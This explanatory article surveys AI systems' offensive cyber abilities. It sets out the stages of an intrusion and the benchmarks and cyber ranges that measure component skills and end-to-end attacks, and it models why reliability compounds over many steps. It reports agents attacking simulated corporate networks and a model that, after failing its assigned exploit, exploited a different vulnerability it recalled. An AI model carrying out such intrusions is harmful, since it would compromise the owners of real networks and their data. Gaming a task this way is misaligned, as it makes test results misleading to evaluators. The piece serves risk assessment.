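# Component cyber skills and end-to-end intrusion capability in AI systems

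## What an intrusion consists of and what counts as a component skill

In an intrusion into a computer network, an attacker has to find a way in, take control of one machine, reach others from it, and then carry out the attack's purpose, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. AI systems became good at some of these steps early. By 2025, language models could find flaws in software, write programs to exploit them, and solve many hacking-contest puzzles. Carrying out a whole intrusion, from a stated goal to stolen data, is a different ability that AI systems developed later.

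The difference matters in practice because a system that handles only one part of an intrusion still needs a skilled person to do the rest, and skilled people are scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that independent experts wrote for governments, full automation would remove this bottleneck and could let attackers work at much greater scale.

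### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical architecture firm has forty employees and about fifty computers. It also has a file server that holds drawings and client contracts, a server that checks everybody's logins, and a remote-access service for people who work from home. An attacker wants the contracts, and nobody at the firm works on security full time.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan later operations. This definition comes from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The firm's website gives names and job titles, and the attacker can see from the internet roughly what software the firm's outward-facing machines run. After an afternoon, the attacker has a short list of possible ways in. Most won't work, but one looks promising because the firm's remote-access service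 is an old version.

The next step is initial access. The old version contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software should forbid. Its maker published a fix a month ago, but the firm has not installed it. The attacker uses an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into control of the machine. If the maker had not yet known of the flaw, it would have been a zero-day, and installing updates would not have protected the firm. Software flaws are a common way in, but not the only one. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Exploits were the way in for 32% of them, voice phishing (talking somebody into giving access over the telephone) for 11%, and email phishing for 6%. The report also estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means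 that attackers routinely struck before a fix existed.

The attacker now has limited control of one machine at the edge of the network. The hijacked account can read little and change even less, and a restart might end the access. So the attacker sets up a way to keep the access, which MITRE calls persistence, and looks for higher permissions. A password that an administrator left on the machine gives the attacker full control of it. Moving from a weak account to a strong one in this way is called privilege escalation.

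The contracts are on another machine, so the attacker needs lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The password works on a bookkeeper's laptop but not on the file server. On the laptop, the attacker learns who administers the login server, and that person's account gives access to nearly everything. On every new machine the attacker has to look around again, and often has to gain privileges again, so the stages tend to repeat rather than run once in order. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly describes the middle of an attack as repeated discovery and exploitation, with more information-gathering in between.

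The last steps are collection and removal. The attacker finds the contracts among a few hundred thousand files, gathers them in one place and sends copies to a machine outside the firm. A thief would stop there, but a ransomware crew would go on to lock the firm's files. Kutscher found that such groups now also target backups, which leaves the victim to pay or rebuild.

The five stages are a simplification. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics, the catalogue's term for an attacker's goals, in attacks on company networks. In April 2026 MITRE split its defence evasion category into two, one for hiding among normal activity and one for breaking security mechanisms. Neither appears in the story of the architects, because nobody there was watching for an attack. Both would be part of every stage on a network where people or systems respond to attacks.

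### What a campaign adds

The attack on the architects might take a capable person two or three days. For a criminal group or an intelligence service, it would be one part of a campaign, which is a sustained operation against one or more real targets.

Someone had to choose this firm over thousands of others, judging whether it held anything worth money, whether it could pay, and whether a break-in would draw too much police attention to be worthwhile. Someone also had to rent servers, register web addresses and open accounts under untraceable names, which MITRE classifies as resource development. To make money from the contracts, someone has to read them and either find a buyer or write a ransom demand that the firm believes.

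An attacker also has to work at staying unnoticed. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Kutscher described one espionage tool that stayed in place for close to 400 days. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover an intrusion that long, the record of how the attacker got in is gone.

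Human attackers often divide this labour. One group gains a foothold and passes it to another, which does the damage. The median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. Thirty percent of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated started from a prior compromise of this kind, twice the share in 2024. Criminals who already trade in access could use an AI system that manages only the early stages or only the late ones, so a system can do harm without end-to-end ability. End-to-end ability changes how many people an attack needs and how much they have to know.

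### Component skills, whole attacks and how researchers test them

A component skill is the ability to do one bounded hacking task, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit, when somebody else has set the task up. Suppose a person gives an AI system a copy of an architecture firm's remote-access software, says that it contains a vulnerability and asks for an exploit. A system that writes one has a component skill, but this doesn't show whether it would have picked this service out of everything the firm exposes or could have continued the attack once inside. An end-to-end intrusion is an attack in which one system or team starts with a stated goal and completes every stage needed to reach it. A campaign is broader and also includes choosing targets, setting up infrastructure, avoiding detection and using the stolen material.

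Researchers measure component skills largely with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format borrowed from hacking contests. Each task is a self-contained security puzzle, solved by recovering a hidden string of characters called the flag, so scoring is easy to automate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, grades its CTF tasks by the skill and experience a human would need. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 report on an Anthropic model, AISI pointed out that even expert-grade tasks test specific skills in isolation.

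To test a whole attack, researchers build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where a multi-step attack can run safely. A small range could be a replica of the architects' network, with made-up contracts on the file server. Testers often plant several flags along the route, so that a failed attempt still shows how far the system got. Some parts of real attacks have had little testing in either format. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the widely used security benchmarks left out exploit chaining, in which an attacker uses several flaws one after another, and command and control, the means of directing compromised machines from outside.

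Researchers usually run these tests on AI agents. A language model by itself only produces text, while an agent is a model that acts in steps through tools, issuing a command, reading the result and then choosing the next command. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions, is called the scaffold. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long. Testers set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, which also serves as a measure of the computing used.

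The token budget and the scaffold can both change a result substantially. In AISI's April 2026 tests, budgets ranged from 2.5 million tokens for the easier CTF tasks to 100 million for a cyber range, where the model was still making progress when it reached the cap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared scaffolds around one model. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and budget together, and if two tests differ in all three, the gap between their scores reveals little about the models.

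### Three meanings of "unaided"

Developers, testers and journalists often write that an AI system hacked something "unaided", "autonomously" or "without human help". These words cover three separate conditions, and a result can meet only one of them.

Most often the writer means that no human acts during the run. A person states the goal and starts the agent, and after that nobody picks the next step, corrects a mistake or approves an action. Even small interventions count, because they can decide the outcome. The January 2025 safety report noted that AI models often produced near misses that a moderately experienced person could easily have corrected. An agent that fails alone might therefore succeed with a few minutes of human help, and a write-up that omits that help is misleading. The share of work done by the AI is also a poor measure of whether it acted alone. In a November 2025 case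 cited in the 2026 edition of the report, a developer estimated that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. The operation does not meet this condition, because humans still stepped in at the critical decisions.

A second condition is that nobody supplies access or credentials at the start. An agent that begins with only the name of the architects' firm has to get through reconnaissance and initial access, while one that begins on the bookkeeper's laptop or with an employee's password skips both stages. AISI stated in April 2026 that its testers had directed the model to attack and had given it network access. Such a start can be realistic, since criminals readily pass footholds to one another. But it shortens the task, and success doesn't show whether the agent could have got in by itself.

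The remaining condition is the scaffold the agent runs in. It may be a general-purpose one that offers little more than a command line, or one that specialists built for hacking, with the stages of an attack laid out in advance, a separate memory for stolen passwords and checks on the model's claims. Some of the expertise in a purpose-built scaffold comes from the people who wrote it. AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving a scaffold for the December 2025 report and raised one model's success rate on its development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A purpose-built scaffold therefore makes it harder to tell what the model can do by itself. It is still suitable for testing what an attacker could do with the model, since attackers can write scaffolds too, and a test with a plain scaffold may understate that danger.

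In the architects example, the strictest reading of "unaided" would require an agent in a general-purpose scaffold to start from the firm's name and obtain the contracts without human intervention. Many results that writers call autonomous fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### How the contrast looked in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks in a way that would favour attackers. Its January 2025 successor reported that AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source software. But it also reported that, on one set of contest tasks, models without guidance solved nothing that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes, and that no published system had yet carried out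 a real-world intrusion autonomously.

During 2025 the component skills improved quickly. In a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, an AI system identified 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in a large body of software. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an October update, cited that result but also noted that AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attack sequences without human guidance. It named humans and AI working together as the main near-term threat.

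AISI's December report had the most detailed measurements. The best models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and one model was the first to complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI also tracked the cyber time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. But AISI wrote that models "still struggle" with realistic challenges that require success at several stages, and on one of its cyber ranges they rarely got past the easiest of the first three flags.

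The February 2026 edition of the safety report still held that no one had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world. Such attacks could have gone unreported, since criminals and intelligence services don't publish their methods, but the statement agreed with the results of laboratory tests in 2025. But in April 2026 AISI reported that an AI system had completed one of its simulated corporate attacks from start to finish for the first time. In August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) described autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks as no longer limited to a few closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files.

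## Why success on the parts does not guarantee success on the whole

An AI agent can be good at every task in an intrusion and still fail most of the intrusions it attempts. One reason is that small chances of failure add up over a long series of steps. Success also depends on whether the agent can recover from a failure, and whole attacks include work that single-task tests leave out.

### The product rule

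Suppose an attack is a fixed series of steps and one failure ends the attempt. If the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of success at each step. If each of *n* steps has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of completing the attack is *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
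|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |

The last column uses 32 steps because AISI's simulated corporate attack of April 2026 had that many. An agent that succeeds at 95% of single tasks would finish only about one such attack in five. Raising the single-task success rate from 90% to 99% makes finishing the attack about 21 times as likely. So the ability to finish whole attacks can seem to appear suddenly, even if the component skills have improved slowly.

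Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to AI agents in general, using time instead of steps. His data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields and recorded how long humans needed for them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

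High reliability is therefore possible only on much shorter tasks. In Ord's model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% length, and the 99% length is about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a larger drop than in Ord's model.

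### Checking the rule against AISI's result

In AISI's test, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. These figures allow a rough check of the product rule. The arithmetic below uses rounded numbers from few runs, and AISI did not publish this analysis.

If every step were equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step. The average run would then complete about 18 steps, and the average failed run about 12. The actual averages were 22 and about 18. The ten runs completed 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the seven that failed. The most likely reason the failed runs got further than predicted is that most steps were easy for the model and its failures clustered at a few hard ones, some way into the attack.

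This is suggestive at best, because with only seven failed runs, chance would typically move their average by three or four steps, and the observed gap is about five. Some runs may also have failed only because they ran out of tokens.

The steps need not be strictly sequential either, since an agent can sometimes skip one or find a way around it. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study by the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Windsor, describes such a case in a smaller test network. An agent planned 20 tasks and failed one, obtaining an administrator's credentials, but it found another way to read the protected file it was after.

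If a few steps are much harder than the rest, improving those steps matters most. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each of thirty steps and 64% of the time on each of two others would complete the whole task about 30% of the time. Making the thirty easy steps perfect would raise the completion rate to 41%, while raising the two hard ones to 90% would double it to 60%. The average success rate across all 32 steps would be about 98% after either change, so it is a poor guide to how often the agent finishes.

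It is also unclear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a long task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord revised his view in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent halfway through an attack is more likely to finish than the constant-risk model implies.

Zhao showed that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure per step falls during a task, because the same curve appears when tasks merely differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its tasks and at 80% in the other half. Over ten steps, it finishes 90% of the easier tasks and 11% of the harder ones, or 51% overall. If it had the average success rate of 89.5% at every step, it would finish 33%. The risk seems to fall over time because the attempts still under way are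 mostly on easier tasks, although the risk within each task never changes.

Running the same agent on the same task several times helps separate the two explanations, because repeated runs agree more often when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs in this way. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, the results counted against a constant or declining risk of failure, though only under assumptions the data could not confirm. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR obtained the human completion times. For now there isn't good evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as an attack proceeds.

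### Retries and recovery

Under the product rule, every failure is final, but an agent can often try again. If a step works 90% of the time, one independent retry raises its success rate to 99%, because both tries fail only 1% of the time. The chance of completing 32 such steps then rises from 3% to 72%. Recovering from errors therefore helps far more than a small gain in skill, since raising the success rate per step from 90% to 92% without a retry would bring the chance of completing all 32 steps only to 7%.

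This calculation holds only if the agent notices that the step failed and the second try has a fresh chance of working. Mamun and colleagues saw both conditions fail. Some agents got stuck in loops, making superficial changes between attempts that kept failing for the same reason. One tried 15 times to obtain a set of credentials, using about 260,000 tokens, and never succeeded. Another failed to obtain administrator access but continued as if it had succeeded. It reused an old password on a new machine, where the password was invalid, and the run ended short of its goal.

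Agents make similar mistakes outside hacking. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. The researchers read failed attempts on three sets of agent tasks and estimated that 20% of the failures on one set, 33% on another and 48% on the third resembled this pattern. They cautioned that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. If earlier errors do lead to more errors, a retry by the same agent working from the same record helps less than the formula suggests.

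A more capable model doesn't necessarily correct itself better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that work on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model corrected only 16.7%. The strongest model made far fewer errors, and the ones it did make may have been the hardest to see. GPT-3.5 is also very old. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that success on long tasks depends less and less on the model and more on the software around it, including how that software catches failures before they compound.

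Models have become better at recovering from mistakes, however. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake. This should help during an intrusion when the failure is obvious, such as a rejected login. But the agents METR tested still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information, and much of the work inside an unfamiliar network is like that.

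### Repeated attacks and the risk of detection

An attacker doesn't need an agent that usually succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. On average, each success costs as much as ten attempts, so the agent could still be profitable if an attempt costs a few dollars.

The value of repeated attempts also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. A 10% success rate could mean that an attack on any target works one time in ten, or that it always works on one target in ten and never on the rest. In the second case, repeating the attack on the same firm doesn't help. Real results seem to lie in between. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the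 runs were independent. Repetition therefore probably helps a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who wants one particular network.

The same arithmetic can help the defender. Suppose that each action on a watched network has a 1% chance of detection. Over 200 actions, or about six for each of 32 steps, the chance of at least one detection is 87%. If failed tries double the number of actions to 400, that chance rises to 98%. To keep the total risk over 200 actions below 10%, the attacker would have to cut the risk per action to about one in 1,900.

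Retries that have no consequences in a test can expose an attacker on a real network. AISI's April range did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts, so the model could keep trying different approaches until its tokens ran out. On a monitored network, each failed login or blocked connection gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, and failed actions are often more conspicuous than successful ones. An agent that succeeds through persistence may therefore do well on an unmonitored range but badly against defenders.

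An attacker who has a copy of the victim's software can work on an exploit for weeks on a private machine, and nobody at the victim's firm will see the failures. But a failed attempt to use the exploit on the victim may alert the defenders and end the operation. More computing power therefore helps most with steps that an attacker can rehearse elsewhere.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Monitoring on many networks covers some kinds of activity and misses others completely, so actions don't all carry the same risk of detection. An alert stops an attack only if somebody acts on it in time. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before discovery, which would give a fast agent time to finish even if it left plenty of traces.

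### What single-task tests leave out

The product rule assumes that the steps are already known. The attacker in the architects example did not know them in advance, and had to choose a way in, give up on dead ends and keep track of what each password opened. In a single-task test, the task writer has already done most of this work, and the agent knows that a solution exists.

Mamun and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of this help. They gave agents a foothold in an isolated company network and asked them to read a protected file on another machine. In one version, an expert supplied a plan of nine tasks, with a way to check each. In another, the agent received only the goal and what it could see from its starting point. The researchers tested five models from late 2025.

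With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best run, completing 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself, but it did not reach the file. That run took 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens, compared with 17 minutes and 129,000 tokens with the plan. GPT-5.1 completed all nine tasks with the plan and two out of ten without it. The models evidently had the component skills for this attack, and much of what they lacked was the ability to decide what to do next and keep track of what they had done.

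Even with the expert's plan, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks in a harder scenario, so planning was not the only difficulty. The fractions of tasks completed with and without the plan aren't directly comparable, because agents without a plan wrote their own task lists. The published figures are the best of several runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

Most single-task tests also leave out stealth and the work of setting up infrastructure. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked evading detection and maintaining access. An agent running a campaign by itself would also have to set up its own infrastructure and carry on if a provider closed its account. Solving a puzzle on a machine that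 the tester has prepared gives no evidence that an agent can do any of this.

### Which stages hold attackers back

The product rule applies to an AI system working alone. Most attackers are people, though, and they can use AI for some stages and do the rest themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger with such attackers is that AI sharply reduces the money, time or rare skill that some stages used to require. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has largely limited such attacks to well-funded groups. If AI did most of that work cheaply, more groups could attempt these attacks, even if a person still had to carry out every other stage.

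On this view, a test score matters to the extent that it reflects a stage that holds attackers back. To find those stages, the researchers chose thirteen attacks with severe consequences, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation. They asked ten offensive-security experts at Google how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

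| Stage | Average share of resources | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malicious tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or destruction) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much progress at one stage can lower the cost of an attack. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. Free installation would save only 3%. However, the money saved may matter less than the expertise. A group with no one who can write an exploit cannot get past that stage by saving time on the others.

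The estimates come from a small panel, and for six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert made the estimate and a second reviewed it. The attacks were also exceptional. A break-in at a forty-person firm might need no new tools, in which case weaponization would cost almost nothing. The researchers proposed updating their selection of attacks over time, as statisticians revise the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

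An AI agent may also fail at stages that cost human attackers little. In the Canadian tests, agents repeatedly struggled to get software running reliably on the right machine and to keep it connected. That work belongs mostly to installation and command and control, the two least costly stages in the Google survey. An agent that gets stuck there could score close to zero on complete attacks and still save a human attacker most of the work, if the human can get it going again.

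## Tests of single skills: capture-the-flag, vulnerability discovery and exploit writing

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, only three of which test whole attacks. Nearly all the others test component skills, and by autumn 2026 the best models had reached or nearly reached the top score on several of these.

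### How a capture-the-flag task works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking contests and gives each a description of the goal, a set of starter files and an evaluator, a program that checks the answer. One task asks the agent to get past a login page that requires one-time codes. The agent receives a copy of the site's files. One file reveals a username and password, and another contains a mistake in how the site checks the codes. The copy holds only a dummy flag, so after working out the attack, the agent has to carry it out on a running server that holds the real one. The agent scores 1 if it submits the real flag and 0 if it doesn't.

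The task setup removes much of an attacker's uncertainty before the agent starts. The description names the server to attack. Zhang and colleagues also supplied a working solution for every task, which shows that a flaw exists and that the agent has what it needs to exploit it. Finding the flag confirms that the attack has succeeded. An agent that gets stuck can therefore be sure that it should keep looking, unlike the attacker in the architects example.

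Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the contest, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, most unguided attempts succeeded on tasks that had taken the fastest team up to 11 minutes, and no model solved a longer one. Less than two years later, according to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, scoring so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure improvement.

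Cheaper models are much weaker. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each with a complete virtual machine as the target. The prompt supplied the target's address and the flag format. The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining first access, and the best model completed 35% of them on average. In preliminary tests, no model captured a final flag. All ten models cost at most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The low scores are therefore evidence about inexpensive models and don't conflict with the much higher scores of frontier models.

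### AISI's suite of narrow tasks

AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI equates the apprentice tier with less than a year of experience. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the skills tested as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

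The easier tiers no longer separate the leading models. Every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 99% of practitioner attempts. Scores on expert tasks have risen fastest. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. In spring 2026, average success rates on these tasks were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

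All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only three more attempts than Mythos Preview. The Decoder puts the gap between them within the margin of error. AISI's April post had given Mythos Preview a higher score, 73%. The reason for the later, lower figure is unclear, but the difference would be about five attempts out of 105, so rerunning the tests or slightly changing the tasks could account for it.

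### Finding vulnerabilities

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills, although many CTF tasks require both. A test of discovery needs some way to tell real flaws from false alarms. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where AI found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities in 2025, the organisers could check answers against a list of what they had planted. Searching for zero-days is closer to an attacker's work, but there is no such list to check against. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for zero-days, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release.

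Much of the 2026 evidence concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The model also found subtle flaws that had gone undetected for years in heavily tested software. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw.

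However, spending on the search rose at the same time, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Results from curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, support this suspicion. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. There may have been little left to find, since the maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

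OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more controlled test. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating-system kernel, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas or directions. Astra, which could run up to 64 sub-agents, got past the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the public release's security features, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. It escalated its privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

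However, OpenAI chose the two targets and reported the results itself. Astra had the source code, working builds and debugging tools from the start, and nobody was defending the targets. Irregular, an outside security-testing company, ran its own tests and did not see Astra succeed against any fully hardened target.

### Writing exploits

Until 2026, many tests counted an exploit as successful if it made the target program crash. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that a crash is only an early stage. Their benchmark uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and awards up to 16 flags for each. A model must first reach the faulty code and make the program misbehave. It must then gain control of some memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage, and extend that control to memory outside it. The final flag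 is for arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever code the attacker chooses.

Each model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. An automatic grader tests each claimed ability with fresh random values, so a model can't pass by printing an expected answer. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

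In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could usually reach the faulty code, and they routinely caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on one flaw, when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws without any special scaffold. The other models evidently understood the flaws well enough to trigger them but failed to turn a crash into code execution. A test that counted a crash as success would have hidden this difference.

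Four months later, OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave each model five attempts at every vulnerability and combined the flags from all five. Arbitrary code execution in any attempt earned full credit. Astra therefore exploited every target at least once. Sol may have fully exploited fewer than 78.5% of the targets, because partial progress also earned credit. A model that earned eight flags on every vulnerability would score 50% without completing any exploits.

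OpenAI also warned that contamination, meaning exposure to the test material during training, may have inflated the results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different known vulnerability in the same software and exploited that instead. A success like this doesn't show that the model could have written an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw, although real attackers also reuse what they know.

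To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. On this set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination probably explains only part of Astra's fall from 100%. Experts knew or strongly suspected that the original flaws allowed arbitrary code execution, and the newer set may include some that don't. OpenAI also describes the newer results as rates of code execution, so partial progress may have earned no credit. The ratio of Astra's score to Sol's is more informative. It rose from 1.3 on the old set to 7 on the new one.

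OpenAI's other tests also show gains, though of very different sizes:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit flaws newer than Astra's training data | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in V8, Linux and other programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
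| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer 262 program files | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 targets, almost all zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The ExploitGym scores look low partly because many of the software flaws it tests can't lead to full control. Its developers told Epoch AI that they expected 60–70% of the flaws in an earlier version to allow it. If the same holds for the current version, Astra solved around two-thirds of what was possible. SRE-Bench used private programs that a model could not have studied in training. Astra's large lead there makes it unlikely that memory of old vulnerabilities explains most of its improvement.

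### Why this work suits AI models

A model that works on a copy of a program can easily check whether an idea is right. In ExploitBench, for example, an agent can rebuild the program, watch it run in a debugger and submit an exploit for grading as many times as its 300 turns allow. A crash that appears in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one is strong evidence that the agent has found the right flaw.

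Some tasks remain out of a model's reach even with repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. So Sol's failures clustered on tasks that it could rarely or never do, and more attempts would have helped less than a better model. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts.

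A reported vulnerability is harder to check than an exploit, since suspicious code may turn out to be harmless. But skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them help each other. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to write exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. That leaves fewer reports for people to check by hand, which matters when a model can produce hundreds.

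Developers can get these abilities without training a model specifically for hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI regards them as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Other parts of an intrusion provide much poorer feedback. An attacker inside the architects' network can see that a password has worked, but not whether anyone has noticed the login, and has no grader to confirm that a folder of contracts is worth stealing.

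### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, turns single-task results into a rate of progress. The method has four steps:

1. AISI assigns each narrow task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks in a simple scaffold, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
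3. From the success rates, it estimates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives the time the horizon takes to double.

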